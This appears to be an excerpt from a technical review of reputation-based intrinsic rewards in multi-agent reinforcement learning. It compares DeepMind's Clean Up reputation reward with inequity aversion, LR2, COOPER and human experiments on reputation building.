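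The reward depends on how far an agent is from the group average, not on its rank. With contribution levels of 16, 3, 1, 0 and 0, the average is again 4. One very generous peer has put everyone else below it, and the agent in second place loses 2.7 for falling behind. With levels of 5, 5, 5, 5 and 0, the average is also 4, and the four agents tied for first place lose 0.18 each because one peer contributes nothing. A person who cared only about being picked ahead of rivals would be unhappy in the first group and content in the second.

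### The reward in the linear public goods game

Contributions might escalate even though no agent is rewarded for leading. Clean Up is too complicated to settle this with algebra, so the following derivation uses the linear public goods game. Neither DeepMind paper applies the reward to that game, so the derivation is not theirs.

Let $k = 1 - M/n$ be the giver's net cost per token, which is 0.6 in the standard game with four players. Let $m$ be the average contribution of the other three players. As a player raises her own contribution $c$, the part of her total reward that depends on $c$ is

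$$-kc \;-\; \alpha \max(0,\, m - c) \;-\; \beta \max(0,\, c - m)$$

Below $m$, one more token lowers her reward by $k$ but raises it by $\alpha$, for a net change of $\alpha - k$. Above $m$, one more token lowers her reward by $k + \beta$. If $\alpha$ is larger than $k$, her reward is highest at $m$. With $\alpha = 2.7$ and $\beta = 0.18$, she gains 2.1 for each token up to $m$ and loses 0.78 for each token beyond it.

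If all four players reason this way, each wants to match the average of the others, and they can all do so only if they all give the same amount. Every common contribution level, whether 20, 7 or nothing, is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no player can do better by changing only her own choice. If $\alpha$ is smaller than $k$, saving tokens is always worth more than keeping up, and the only equilibrium is the selfish one, in which everyone gives nothing.

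The reputation reward thus turns a social dilemma into a coordination problem. All the players earn more in the equilibrium at 20 tokens than in the one at zero, but the reward does not move them from the zero equilibrium to the better one.

Suppose that players enjoyed leading, so that each token above the others' average earned a bonus $g$ in place of the penalty $\beta$. If $g$ were larger than $k$, another token would always be worth giving, and everyone would give everything. If $g$ were smaller than $k$, the players would stop at the average as before.

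The equilibria above zero are also fragile. Suppose one of the four players doesn't care about reputation and always gives nothing, while the other three start at 20 tokens and then match the average of what the other players gave in the previous round. Each of the three sees two players at 20 and one at zero, and so gives 13.3 in the second round. Their contributions then fall to 8.9 and 5.9, and are below one token each by the ninth round. Contributions also fell in Fehr and Gächter's basic game, though its participants were anonymous and had no reputation to protect. All agents in the DeepMind model have a substantial $\alpha$, so the group has no such unconditional free rider.

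These results use the average of the other players because it simplifies the algebra. The table of five agents uses the average of the whole group, including the agent itself. An agent's gap from the group average is $(n-1)/n$ times its gap from the others' average, so switching averages only rescales both weights. With four players, $\alpha$ would have to exceed 0.8 under the group average instead of 0.6.

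### When the others are hard to predict

So far the player has known what the others would give. If she has to guess, the difference between the two penalties matters. Similarly, a shopkeeper ordering fresh bread should order more than the expected demand if running out costs more than throwing a loaf away.

Let $F(c)$ be the probability that the others' average turns out to be at or below $c$. One more token costs $k$ for certain. With probability $1 - F(c)$ she is still behind, and the token saves her $\alpha$. With probability $F(c)$ she is already level or ahead, and it costs her $\beta$. She should stop where these balance:

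$$\alpha\,(1 - F(c)) - \beta\, F(c) - k = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad F(c) = \frac{\alpha - k}{\alpha + \beta}$$

In the example, this is $2.1 / 2.88$, or 0.73. She should choose a contribution that has a 73 percent chance of being at least as high as the others' average. If she thinks their average is equally likely to be anywhere between 5 and 15 tokens, she gives 12.3, although she expects them to give 10.

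The best choice lies above the median of what she expects whenever

$$\alpha - \beta > 2k$$

In the example, 2.52 is greater than 1.2. In any linear public goods game that is a social dilemma, $k$ is below 1, so $2k$ is below 2. The smallest difference that the DeepMind weights allow is $2.4 - 0.20 = 2.2$. If contributions were measured in tokens, every agent would therefore lean toward contributing more in every such game.

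This lean can make contributions escalate even if the players have no wish to lead and are only trying not to fall behind. Suppose all four players give 12.3, and each then expects the others to land within 5 tokens of that level. They will next give 14.6, then 16.9, then 19.2, and will reach the limit of 20 in the fifth round. If they become confident about one another before then, the climb stops, because matching a known average is again the best they can do. The climb also depends on the penalty for falling behind being much the larger of the two. With equal weights, the condition could never hold, and uncertainty would pull contributions down.

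The uncertainty here is about what the others will do. This differs from corrupting the scores, as Hughes and colleagues do to simulate anonymity, because the agent computes its penalty from those scores and so learns from a distorted signal.

The derivation also uses numbers from Clean Up, where $\alpha$ is the reward lost on each step for each unit of a decaying score, and there is no set conversion from that unit to tokens. The qualitative results hold on any scale where $\alpha$ is large enough compared with $k$, but the 73 percent figure depends on the scale chosen.

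### How large is the penalty?

The scale of the reward also raises a problem for the model. Hughes and colleagues state that once training has settled, the intrinsic reward is always much smaller than the extrinsic reward ($|r_i| \ll |r_e|$). From this they argue that the agents have no pure taste for altruism and that the intrinsic reward mainly nudges learning towards cleaning.

The published numbers do not fit that statement. In the identifiable condition, groups of five agents earned an average of 604 points in a 1,000-step episode, or about 0.12 per agent per step. An agent whose contribution level is 1 below the average loses 2.7 per step, about 22 times as much. A gap of 1 is small, since a single step of cleaning adds 1 to an agent's contribution level.

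Small gaps are also hard to avoid, even in a perfectly fair group. The five agents in a group cleaned for a combined average of 422 steps per episode. If they took strict turns, with each agent cleaning for 10 steps and starting 24 steps after the previous one started, they would clean for about 417 steps per episode. At the end of each turn, the five scores would be roughly 9.0, 4.3, 2.1, 1.0 and 0.5. Averaged over the rotation, the penalty would be about 2.9 per agent per step, or 24 times what the agent earns from apples. The agents could avoid the penalty by all cleaning at the same time, but they tended to take turns.

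The incentive to clean looks just as disproportionate. For an agent that is behind and will stay behind, one step of cleaning narrows the gap by 0.8, because the agent's own score rises by 1 and the average by 0.2. This saves 2.16 immediately, and the saving then fades as the score decays. With the model's discount factor of 0.99, the total value is

$$\frac{2.7 \times 0.8}{1 - 0.97 \times 0.99} \approx 54$$

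All the apples the agent can expect to eat from then on, at 0.12 per step and with the same discounting, are worth about 12. Taken literally, the formula makes one step of cleaning worth more than four times as much as all those apples.

The paper's statistical test does not resolve this. It compares the two rewards across 840 pairs of values in each condition (120 agents in seven episodes). The intrinsic reward was significantly lower than the extrinsic reward in both the identifiable condition ($t = 103.6$) and the anonymous one ($t = 67.8$). But the intrinsic reward can never be above zero and the average extrinsic reward is positive, so the test, as described, would give the same result for a penalty of 0.001 per step as for one of 1,000. It would bear on the claim only if it compared absolute sizes, which the description does not mention.

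The formula and the statement would agree if a scaling factor shrank the scores or the penalty before the agents received them. In the rotation above, the factor would have to divide the penalty by about 240 to reduce it to a tenth of the apple reward. Neither the 2021 paper nor the 2025 paper gives such a factor in its main text or supplement, and both use the same formula, weights and smoothing. The code statement in the 2025 paper covers the Clean Up environment but does not mention the agents. The mismatch is unexplained, so anyone who rebuilds the model from the papers has to choose how much weight to give reputation relative to apples.

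That decision matters. In a short review of earlier methods, Song and colleagues warn that using reputation as an intrinsic reward can be sensitive to the choice of reward function and needs careful balancing against extrinsic reward to avoid unintended behaviour. One method that they use for comparison, called LR2, ties the two together by multiplication. An agent's reputation among its neighbours runs from −1 to 1, and the agent receives its game reward multiplied by

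$$0.5 + 0.5 \times \text{reputation}$$

An agent with the best possible reputation keeps everything it earns, one with a neutral reputation keeps half, and one with the worst keeps nothing. Reputation therefore can't outweigh the game reward, whatever its units. The DeepMind formula adds the two rewards, so their relative size depends on the units of the score and the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

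Even if the penalty is small at the end of training, it could still be shaping what the agents do. A parking fine that everybody avoids brings in no money, but it still changes how people park. The total penalty measures how far agents still are from the average, while the strength of the motive depends on what they would lose by moving further from it.

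## How it differs from inequity aversion

The reputation reward compares what players give, while inequity aversion compares what they end up with. In simple games, a player who gives less also ends up with more, so the two can look like the same motive. They differ even there, because the reputation reward mainly penalizes giving less than others, while inequity aversion mainly penalizes ending up with less. In Clean Up, skill and luck also affect how many apples a player eats, so a player can incur a penalty under one model but not the other.

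### Envy and guilt

In 1999 Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, set out to explain why people reject unfair offers and pay to punish free riders, yet behave selfishly in competitive markets. They assumed that some people are purely selfish and that others also dislike unequal outcomes. If $x_i$ is player $i$'s payoff in a group of $n$, that player's utility is

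$$U_i = x_i - \frac{E_i}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(0,\, x_j - x_i) - \frac{G_i}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(0,\, x_i - x_j)$$

$E_i$ is the weight on earning less than others (disadvantageous inequity), and $G_i$ is the weight on earning more (advantageous inequity). Fehr and Schmidt call these weights α and β, but those letters already stand for the two penalties in the reputation reward. $E$ and $G$ are short for envy and guilt, the usual loose names for the two aversions.

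Fehr and Schmidt assume that $G$ is never larger than $E$, so people mind being worse off at least as much as they mind being better off. They also keep $G$ between 0 and 1. In a two-player game, someone who is ahead and has a $G$ of 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. With a $G$ of 1, the same person would throw a dollar away to narrow the lead, which Fehr and Schmidt find implausible. They set no upper limit on $E$. Someone with an $E$ of 4 would pay a dollar to reduce a richer player's payoff by $1.25.

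They chose typical weights to fit the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can accept the split or reject it, leaving both with nothing. For envy, they gave 30 percent of people a weight of 0, 30 percent 0.5, 30 percent 1 and 10 percent 4. For guilt, they gave 30 percent a weight of 0, 30 percent 0.25 and 40 percent 0.6.

This formula needs final payoffs, which an agent in the middle of a game does not have. For Markov games, *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) therefore replaces each payoff with a running score of recent rewards:

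$$s_j^t = \gamma\lambda\, s_j^{t-1} + r_j^t$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\lambda$ sets how quickly old rewards fade. On each step, agent $i$ receives

$$r_i^t - \frac{E_i}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(0,\, s_j^t - s_i^t) - \frac{G_i}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(0,\, s_i^t - s_j^t)$$

Without the smoothing, an agent would incur a guilt penalty when it ate an apple and an envy penalty a moment later when a neighbour ate one. The contribution level in the reputation reward uses the same smoothing, but it adds up cleaning steps instead of apples.

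### Giving less is earning more

In the linear public goods game, the pot pays every player the same amount. If all players start with the same endowment $e$, the difference between two players' payoffs is therefore just the difference between what they kept:

$$u_i - u_j = (e - c_i) - (e - c_j) = c_j - c_i$$

For example, in a group with three full givers and one free rider, the free rider ended with 44 tokens and each giver with 24. The gap of 20 is the amount the free rider kept, and it would be the same for any multiplier.

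Neither DeepMind paper mentions that the two aversions switch roles when players compare reputations instead of money. A player falls behind in reputation exactly when she gets ahead in money, so the penalty for having a lower reputation than her peers acts like guilt over earning more, and the penalty for having a higher one acts like envy of those who earn more.

| In this game, a player who | Inequity aversion | Reputation reward |
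|---|---|---|
| gives less, and so earns more | Guilt: 0 to 0.6 in Fehr and Schmidt's estimates | Falling-behind penalty: 2.7 on average |
| gives more, and so earns less | Envy: 0 to 4 in Fehr and Schmidt's estimates | Getting-ahead penalty: 0.18 on average |

Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being exploited at least as much as they mind exploiting others. Translated into payoffs, the reputation reward implies that they mind exploiting others about 15 times as much as being exploited. This ratio does not depend on the units of contribution, so it holds even though the size of the penalty relative to the reward from apples is uncertain.

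The two models also differ when the experimenter destroys whatever goes into the pot, so that a player loses a full token for each one given and nobody benefits. An inequity-averse player will never give in this case, because the guilt weight $G$ is below 1. But if contributions are counted in tokens, a player with a falling-behind penalty of 2.7 will still match what the others give. The reputation reward, like signalling theory, therefore allows people to keep up with one another in pure waste, while Fehr and Schmidt's model rules it out.

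In the ordinary game, the two models have the same threshold for giving. Fehr and Schmidt show that a player gives nothing, whatever the others do, if $M/n + G$ is below 1. The condition derived earlier for the reputation reward is the same, with $\alpha$ in place of $G$.

A person could also have both motives. If the other players all give the same amount, and she compares her contribution with theirs, each token she gives below that amount lowers her utility by $G$ because she is richer and by $\alpha$ because she is less generous. Her contributions reveal only the sum of the two, so an experimenter who watches people play this game with equal endowments and visible contributions cannot tell how much of their giving comes from guilt about money and how much from concern for reputation.

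### When contributions and payoffs come apart

In Clean Up, people who cleaned more than the rest of their group tended to eat fewer apples, though individual players may not follow this pattern.

| Case | Reputation reward | Inequity aversion |
|---|---|---|
| A player cleans for a long time but aims badly and removes little pollution | No falling-behind penalty, and a small getting-ahead penalty if she is above the average | Envy, because she has eaten few apples |
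| A player cleans as much as the average, then finds a thick patch of apples | No penalty | Guilt, which he can reduce by eating less |
| Players cannot see who has cleaned | Less reliable pressure to match the others | No change, if they still know what everyone earns |
| A player can fine somebody richer | No gain from the fine itself | Relief from envy, which may be worth the cost |
| Players start with unequal endowments | Pressure to give equal amounts | Pressure on the rich to give more |

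The clumsy cleaner avoids the penalty for falling behind only because Hughes and colleagues count steps of cleaning. If they counted the pollution removed instead, she would fall behind despite working as hard as anyone. Inequity aversion ignores both effort and skill, and it makes her better off in the orchard, where she can catch up with the others in apples collected.

The lucky eater raises the question of whether people object to unequal outcomes or to the behaviour that causes them. Fehr and Schmidt describe an experiment by Sally Blount on the ultimatum game, in which either the proposer or a random device chose the offer. Some people rejected unequal offers even from the random device, which fits inequity aversion and is a problem for any account based only on conduct. But the smallest amount people would accept was significantly higher when the proposer made the offer, which suggests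 that conduct matters too. Fehr and Schmidt's formula leaves conduct out unless the weights change with the situation.

#### Unequal endowments

With endowments $e_i$ and $e_j$, the difference between two payoffs becomes

$$u_i - u_j = (e_i - e_j) - (c_i - c_j)$$

Suppose two players have 30 tokens, two have 10, and the multiplier is 1.6. If everyone gives 10, the rich players end with 36 and the poor ones with 16. The reputation reward then includes no penalty, but inequity aversion gives the rich players a guilt penalty and the poor ones an envy penalty. If the rich players give 20 each and the poor ones give nothing, the pot is the same size and everyone ends with 26, so inequity aversion imposes no penalty. But the reputation reward penalizes each poor player by 27 for giving 10 tokens less than the average, and each rich player by 1.8 for giving 10 more.

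An inequity-averse agent can also mistake a culprit for a victim. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prisoner's dilemma in which one prisoner serves an extra five years whatever the outcome, because of an earlier conviction. If she betrays a partner who stays silent, she serves five years and the partner serves three. An agent that compares payoffs would treat her as the victim. In games where agents differ in this way, Demir and colleagues found that methods based on equal rewards could push agents towards defection. Cooperation emerged faster when they measured each agent's recent rewards against its own lowest and highest so far, and expected more from agents with a larger effect on the environment.

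A reward based on contributions would reflect the betrayal, because it depends on what each player did. But it has a similar flaw when players differ in how much they can give. A player who gives all 10 of her tokens falls behind three others who each give 20 of their 30. Scoring contributions as a share of what each player could have given would correct this. This problem doesn't arise in Clean Up, where all players have the same tools and amount of time.

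#### Unseen contributions

Hughes and colleagues argue that anonymity should not affect inequity-averse agents, because their motive depends on how rewards are distributed, not on who receives them. This is reasonable for agents that receive everyone's smoothed rewards as an input, but people have to keep track of the others' apples themselves. In the human version of the game, players saw only their own earnings on screen, and in the anonymous condition the other players all looked alike.

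Seeing one another's contributions may help people work out who is earning more. Fehr and Schmidt point out that players who understand how payoffs arise can compare themselves with others without being told the final amounts. Anonymity could therefore weaken people's envy and guilt as well as their concern for reputation, so if people clean less when they are anonymous, that would not by itself rule out inequity aversion.

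#### Fining a richer player

In Clean Up, a fine doesn't change the target's contribution level, so an agent with the reputation reward gains nothing from it unless the target later behaves differently. An envious agent can gain immediately. With five agents and an $E$ of 5, being 10 behind one other agent lowers its reward by 12.5 on each step. A fine takes 1 from the sender and 50 from the target, which removes that penalty. Losing 1 may put the sender further behind the other three agents, lowering its reward by up to 3.75, but the sender still gains at least 7.75 on that step.

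*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* includes small two-player games that isolate this motive. In one, an agent could press a button to remove all the uncollected apples of a neighbour who had started with twice as many. Envious agents pressed it even though they gained nothing, and selfish agents did not. In another game, agents prone to guilt pressed a button that sent their own remaining apples to a neighbour who had none. These games have no public good, so the reputation reward gives no prediction for them unless the designer counts a button press as a contribution.

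Experiments with anonymous people also favor inequity aversion here. In the public goods games without punishment that Fehr and Schmidt reviewed, 73 percent of 1,042 participants gave nothing in the last round, which is expected under their estimated weights. In a typical group of four, each token in the pot returns half a token to the giver, and the group can sustain giving only if all four members have the higher guilt weight of 0.6. The chance of that is $0.4^4$, or 2.6 percent.

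When players can punish each other, a few envious contributors can make free riding unprofitable for selfish players. Fehr and Schmidt calculate that about 61 percent of random groups of four would contain enough such contributors. When Fehr and Gächter's experiment allowed punishment, roughly 80 percent of players contributed everything in the last round. The two figures match only loosely, and the calculation assumes that the most envious people are also the most prone to guilt. But these players had no reputations to protect, so the reputation reward doesn't explain why they paid to punish.

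#### The average or each person

Fehr and Schmidt compare a player with every other player separately, whereas the reputation reward uses the group average. *ERC* (Bolton and Ockenfels, 2000), a rival theory of fairness based on people's own payoff and their relative standing, also uses the average. Fehr and Schmidt object that such a theory cannot explain why contributors punish free riders in particular, because a contributor who earns less than the average could narrow the gap equally well by fining another contributor.

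The choice affects whether cooperation survives a free rider under the reputation reward. In the earlier example, three players started at 20 tokens and a fourth always gave nothing. Contributions kept falling because each contributor matched the average of the others.

Now suppose a contributor compares herself with each of the others separately, and the formula divides both penalties by three. If she gives one token less, she gains 0.6 in money, and her penalty for being ahead of the free rider shrinks by 0.06. But she falls behind the two other contributors, with a penalty of 0.9 for each. She loses 1.14 overall, so she keeps giving 20. Even if two of the four players gave nothing, each of the remaining two would still lose 0.18 by giving one token less.

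Comparing person by person protects cooperation only because the penalty for falling behind is much larger than the penalty for being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt also compare person by person, but they assume that envy is at least as strong as guilt and that guilt is below 1, so a single selfish player in this game is enough to make everybody give nothing. Whether people in a real group watch the average or particular individuals could therefore matter as much as how strongly they care about their reputations.

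### Guilt in Clean Up, envy in Harvest

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* tested the two aversions separately in groups of five agents, using the games Clean Up and Harvest. Harvest has an orchard but no river. Apples regrow faster when other apples remain nearby, and a patch that the agents strip completely never recovers, so agents cooperate by leaving apples unpicked.

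| Agents | Clean Up | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Poor results | Poor results |
| Averse to earning more (guilt) | Large improvement, but most of the group must have the aversion | Small improvement when all five have it |
| Averse to earning less (envy) | No improvement | Large improvement, even with one such agent |

Guilt works in Clean Up because an agent that has eaten more than the others can close the gap by cleaning, which grows apples for them to eat. Envy only gives agents a reason to fine one another, and agents do not learn to clean by being fined for eating. In Harvest, however, an agent that stays away from the orchard to avoid fines is doing what the group needs. The envious agents preserved the orchard this way but lost a lot of reward to fines. Guilt is less useful in Harvest because the gap between agents changes quickly with the layout of the apples, which makes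 it a noisy signal of when to hold back.

The researchers also delayed the internal signal so that agents felt guilt or envy some time after the events that caused it, and the benefit disappeared in both games. This supports their explanation that inequity aversion helps with temporal credit assignment, since guilt penalises an agent while it is still eating. The reputation reward helps in a similar way but more directly, because cleaning raises an agent's score immediately. To avoid guilt, an agent has to wait until the others have eaten or eat less itself.

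The falling-behind penalty corresponds to guilt, the aversion that produced cleaning, so the Clean Up result agrees with the weights that Hughes and colleagues later chose. The sizes of the weights are harder to compare because the 2018 weights apply to smoothed apples rather than smoothed steps of cleaning. The best results in 2018 came with a guilt weight of only 0.05 and an envy weight of 5.

The groups also divided the work differently. Among the guilt-prone agents, two of the five did most of the cleaning, and the group earned a high return. Agents with the reputation reward took turns. Their reward heavily penalizes agents who leave the cleaning to others. If two agents cleaned without pause, their contribution levels would approach 33, the average would be about 13, and each of the other three would lose about 36 per step at the published weights.

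Later tests of inequity aversion in these games have had mixed results. In a four-agent version of Clean Up, *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) reports that inequity-averse agents failed to learn effectively. Agents trained on the group's total reward did learn, but one of them mostly cleaned while another monopolised the apples. In Harvest, *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* reports that inequity-averse agents learned quickly, but their rewards fell over an episode. A mixture of altruism and fairness gave steadier harvests.

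Mohamed and colleagues had more success in Clean Up after adding a forecast of each agent's likely future rewards to the smoothed rewards. Without the forecast, an agent that has just cleaned the river looks worse off than its peers, although apples will soon grow for it. Their agents also could not see one another's rewards. Each agent learned to predict its own reward from what it saw and did, then used the same method to estimate the others' rewards. With inequity aversion, these agents produced more in Clean Up than agents that saw the true rewards, and the worst-off agent received more than twice as much. Inequity aversion can therefore work from observed behaviour, as the reputation reward does, but agents must infer what others have gained instead of just counting what others have done.

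### Other motives for cleaning

Hughes and colleagues review several other intrinsic rewards that researchers tried in Clean Up between 2018 and 2020. Agents with a social value orientation aim for a particular ratio between their own rewards and the average of the others', and groups whose members had different targets did better than groups whose members shared the same target. Another reward led some agents to imitate how "nice" their peers were. It is the most similar to the reputation reward, which also leads agents to match what others do. Agents motivated by social influence received extra reward when their actions changed what others did next. Another study used evolution to select the strength of such motives. Altruistic motives failed to evolve when each agent's success depended only on its own reward, but could evolve when the members of a group shared one another's success.

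More recent work looks more closely at which agents make the sacrifices that cooperation requires. Mohamed and colleagues gave each agent a record of what everyone seemed to have earned in past episodes, which reduced the value of further gains to an agent that had been ahead. They tested it in a game called Escape Room, where some agents must give up reward to pull a lever before others can leave. The same agents always pulled the lever when they had no record, but the agents shared the job once it was added. The record carries over between episodes, whereas reputation in the DeepMind model resets to zero in every episode.

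Another approach is to learn the reward instead of choosing a motive in advance. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano, 2026) does this in a small game like Harvest, in which two agents share a tree with 16 apples. The researchers ranked recordings of play by how well the group withstood disruptions, taking into account how much each agent ate, how many apples remained, how equal the shares were and how long agents went without food. They fitted a reward function that gave higher totals to the better recordings. Agents trained on a mixture of this reward and their own apples depleted the tree less often. Such a reward may be useful for designing agents, but it need not correspond to any motive that a person could have, particularly when a neural network computes it, whereas researchers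 can test predictions based on envy, guilt and concern for reputation in experiments with people.

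## Reputation valued for itself or for what it earns

An agent may clean the river because it dislikes having a worse reputation than its peers, or because it expects a bad reputation to cost it something later. A designer can also make an agent's reputation determine how much its earnings count. If $r_e$ is the extrinsic reward and $P$ is the agent's reputation, the agent learns to maximise a different quantity in each case:

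| Design | What the agent maximises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in reward | $r_e$ plus a term that depends on reputation | The reputation reward |
| Information | $r_e$ alone, though the agent can observe reputations | COOPER |
| Rescaled payoff | $r_e \times [\,w + (1-w)P\,]$ | LR2 |

In Song and colleagues' method, COOPER, agents learn from the game's payoffs alone how to rate one another. *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Yao and colleagues, 2025) introduces LR2, short for Learning with Reputation Reward. The weight $w$ lies between 0 and 1, and at $w = 1$ reputation has no effect on the reward.

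### When a good reputation stops being useful

The designs lead to different behaviour once reputation no longer brings any benefit from others. The predictions below assume that agents have trained in this situation and learned how it works. An agent new to it would probably behave as before.

| Situation | Built-in reward | Information | Rescaled payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is the last round | Contributes as before | Stops | Depends on how fast ratings change |
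| Nobody can see what the agent does | Contributes as before, if it still knows the scores | Stops | Stops |
| Peers do not act on reputation | Keeps matching what they contribute | Stops | Contributes, if they still rate it |

A built-in reward applies the penalty on the same step as the behaviour, so the incentive does not depend on future rewards. At the published weights, an agent well behind its peers immediately reduces its penalty by 2.16 if it cleans for one step. This is about twice the value of an apple, and the agent benefits even if the episode ends before new apples can grow.

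An LR2 agent's choice in the last round depends on the ratings. Suppose it has a perfect reputation of 1, $w$ is 0.5, and its partner is about to cooperate. Cooperating yields 1 and defecting yields 1.3. Defection is worse only if the agent's reputation falls below about 0.54 in that same round, because $1.3 \times (0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.54)$ is about 1. Reputation in LR2 is a running average, so one defection may not lower it that far.

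Competitive altruism depends on an audience, but the reward in the DeepMind model does not. The reward is based on an agent's contribution level and the group average, and neither depends on whether anyone is watching. In the anonymous condition, Hughes and colleagues add noise to the contributions that agents see. This makes it harder for an agent to compare itself with others, but the agent gets no signal that others can't see its own contributions clearly. The reward is therefore closer to a private standard, set by what peers do, than to a wish to be seen as generous.

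### Strategic reputation building in people

People respond strongly to whether others can see their record. Engelmann and Fischbacher (2009), in *Indirect reciprocity and strategic reputation building in an experimental helping game*, paired 80 students in Zurich at random in each of 80 rounds. One student in each pair could pay 6 points to give the other 15. A student's score was the number of times they had helped in their last five opportunities. Each student's score was public (shown to potential helpers) for half of the experiment and private for the other half.

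| | Recipient's score is public | Recipient's score is private |
|---|---|---|
| Helper's score is public | 74% helped | 69% helped |
| Helper's score is private | 37% helped | 32% helped |

Students helped about half as often when helping could no longer improve their public scores. The reputation reward does not depend on visibility, so it would not produce that drop. But payoff-seeking cannot explain why students with private scores still helped about a third of the time, or why they helped generous recipients more often than stingy ones.

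Individual students differed widely. Twenty of the 80 never helped when their score was private but did so several times when it was public. In all, 43 students, including these 20, at least doubled their helping rate in public. Helping declined only in the last two rounds, and almost all of the decline came from these 43, as one would expect if they valued reputation for what it earned.

The scores that people aimed for are harder to interpret. A public score of 4 out of 5 was the most profitable, earning an average of 2.42 points a round, compared with 1.92 for a perfect score. Students with public scores helped more when below 4 and less when above it, which Engelmann and Fischbacher interpret as strategic. An aversion to falling behind, combined with a milder dislike of getting ahead, could produce a similar pattern, since 4 was also the most common public score. But students with private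 scores did not adjust their helping in this way, so any such aversion would have to depend on others seeing the score.

People may help in private because they care about others, out of habit from ordinary life, or to look good to the experimenter. It is hard to distinguish these reasons from valuing a good reputation for itself by observing behaviour alone, and brain imaging may offer a more direct way.

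### Learning what a reputation is worth

An agent that cares only about payoff has to discover that reputation matters. Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, explain why ordinary trial and error makes this difficult. A gift costs the giver immediately, while the benefit arrives only after the recipient has rated the giver, other agents have seen the rating and one of them has decided to give more. In simplified form, giving a little more is worthwhile if

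$$b \times \frac{\text{change in others' gifts}}{\text{change in my reputation}} \times \frac{\text{change in my reputation}}{\text{change in my gift}} > c$$

where $c$ is the cost of a full gift, $b$ is its value to whoever receives it, and the gifts from others add up over later meetings. If peers ignore reputation, the first fraction is zero and giving is a waste.

The agent in *The Reciprocity Gradient* estimates both fractions. It observes how each other agent gives and rates, fits a model of each, and calculates how changing its own behaviour would affect everyone's ratings and, through them, its own payoff. In one test, it faced an agent that always defected and another that gave more when both its own reputation and its partner's were high. The learner therefore had reason to give that second agent good ratings as well as to earn them. It reached about 99 percent of the payoff available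 under full cooperation, without any intrinsic reward. When each pair could meet only once, the figure fell to 79 percent.

LR2 and several standard learning methods failed the same test, giving almost nothing whatever the recipient's reputation. The comparison is somewhat unfair to LR2, which was designed for populations in which everybody learns to rate and be rated. In this test, a single learner joined a population whose members followed fixed rules, and some of them already rewarded a good reputation.

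#### COOPER

Song and colleagues let all ten agents learn at once. Ratings run from −1 to 1, and a round has three steps:

1. The agent revises its ratings after seeing those of its neighbours in a network.
2. It plays a randomly chosen partner, taking into account the partner's rating and its own standing.
3. It updates the partner's rating on the basis of their last two encounters.

The main part of training minimises

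$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \hat{A}_t \log \pi(a_t \mid o_t,\ \text{updated ratings})\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the probability of the chosen action $a_t$, $o_t$ is what the agent observes, and $\hat{A}_t$ measures how much better the payoff turned out than expected. The agent's own networks compute the ratings, so an adjustment that makes a profitable action more likely also changes how the agent rates others. A high rating has no value except in helping the agent choose actions that pay.

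In the main game, a donation game, the helper loses 0.3 and the partner gains 0.5. Agents in a network with a few well-connected hubs cooperated 73 percent of the time, while agents that used the same learning algorithm without the rating modules ended up defecting. Cooperation fell to 40 percent with 30 agents and 34 percent with 60, perhaps because news took longer to spread. It fell to 47 percent when ten agents could lie about their ratings. In another game, two agents collect coloured coins, and an agent that takes a coin of the other's colour gains 1 while the other loses 2. The improvement there was moderate.

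A single COOPER agent among agents with fixed rules behaved much as the information design predicts. When the others defected unless a partner's reputation was above 0.5, it cooperated enough to pass that threshold and then benefited from their cooperation. In a mixed population, it cooperated slightly less with agents that helped everyone regardless of reputation, but it did not exploit them fully because the other agents would have found out.

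When all agents learn together, the ratings that emerge are sometimes closer to a record of whose turn it is to receive help than to a reputation for generosity. In a fully connected network, an agent lowers a partner's rating by about 1 after helping it and raises the rating by about 1 after refusing. It helps partners rated above −0.3 and refuses those below −0.6. Two agents that follow this rule help each other in one round, earning 0.2 each, and refuse in the next, earning nothing.

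Song and colleagues argue that this norm is stable because an agent that defects when it should help earns 0.5 but loses 0.3 in the next round, for the same two-round total of 0.2 as following the rule. But this assumes that the defector goes back to following the rule. In their simplified two-agent version, each agent's next move depends only on its own last move, so a partner who always defects earns 0.5 every other round, averaging 0.25 per round, compared with 0.1 for following the rule. The trained networks also use gossip and the agent's own standing, and may be harder to exploit than the simplified rule.

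#### Language models that gossip

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), self-interested agents built on large language models shared open-ended gossip and used it to identify and shun defectors, which increased cooperation. Models with stronger reasoning followed their incentives more closely when deciding whether to cooperate, while chat models often cooperated even when it was a poor strategy.

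The stronger reasoners resemble agents that use reputation as information. The chat models seem disposed to cooperate regardless of what it earns them, but this need not come from a concern for reputation, since training a model to be helpful to users could have the same effect.

### How LR2 works

Ren and colleagues place 400 agents on a grid, where each repeatedly plays the prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0. If only one cooperates, the defector gets a temptation payoff $T > 1$ and the cooperator gets $S < 0$.

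Each agent has two neural networks. One decides whether to cooperate, based on the reputations of the agent and its neighbours. The other rates each neighbour between 0 and 1. An agent's reputation is a running average of its neighbours' ratings:

$$P_t = \rho P_{t-1} + (1-\rho) \times \text{average new rating}$$

where $\rho$ sets how slowly reputation changes. With $w$ at 0.5, the worst reputation halves the agent's payoff, whereas it wipes out the payoff in the variant that Song and colleagues tested.

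The rating network is trained to account for the effects of its ratings one step ahead. Ratings change what neighbours earn, which changes how they learn to play, which then affects the rater's own payoff. Training rewards ratings that lead neighbours to behave in ways that benefit the rater, and penalises ratings that differ from other agents' ratings of the same neighbour. The published formula for the benefit always gives zero, because it adds up the differences between the payoff from each neighbour and the average over all neighbours. The implementation presumably makes the comparison for one neighbour at a time.

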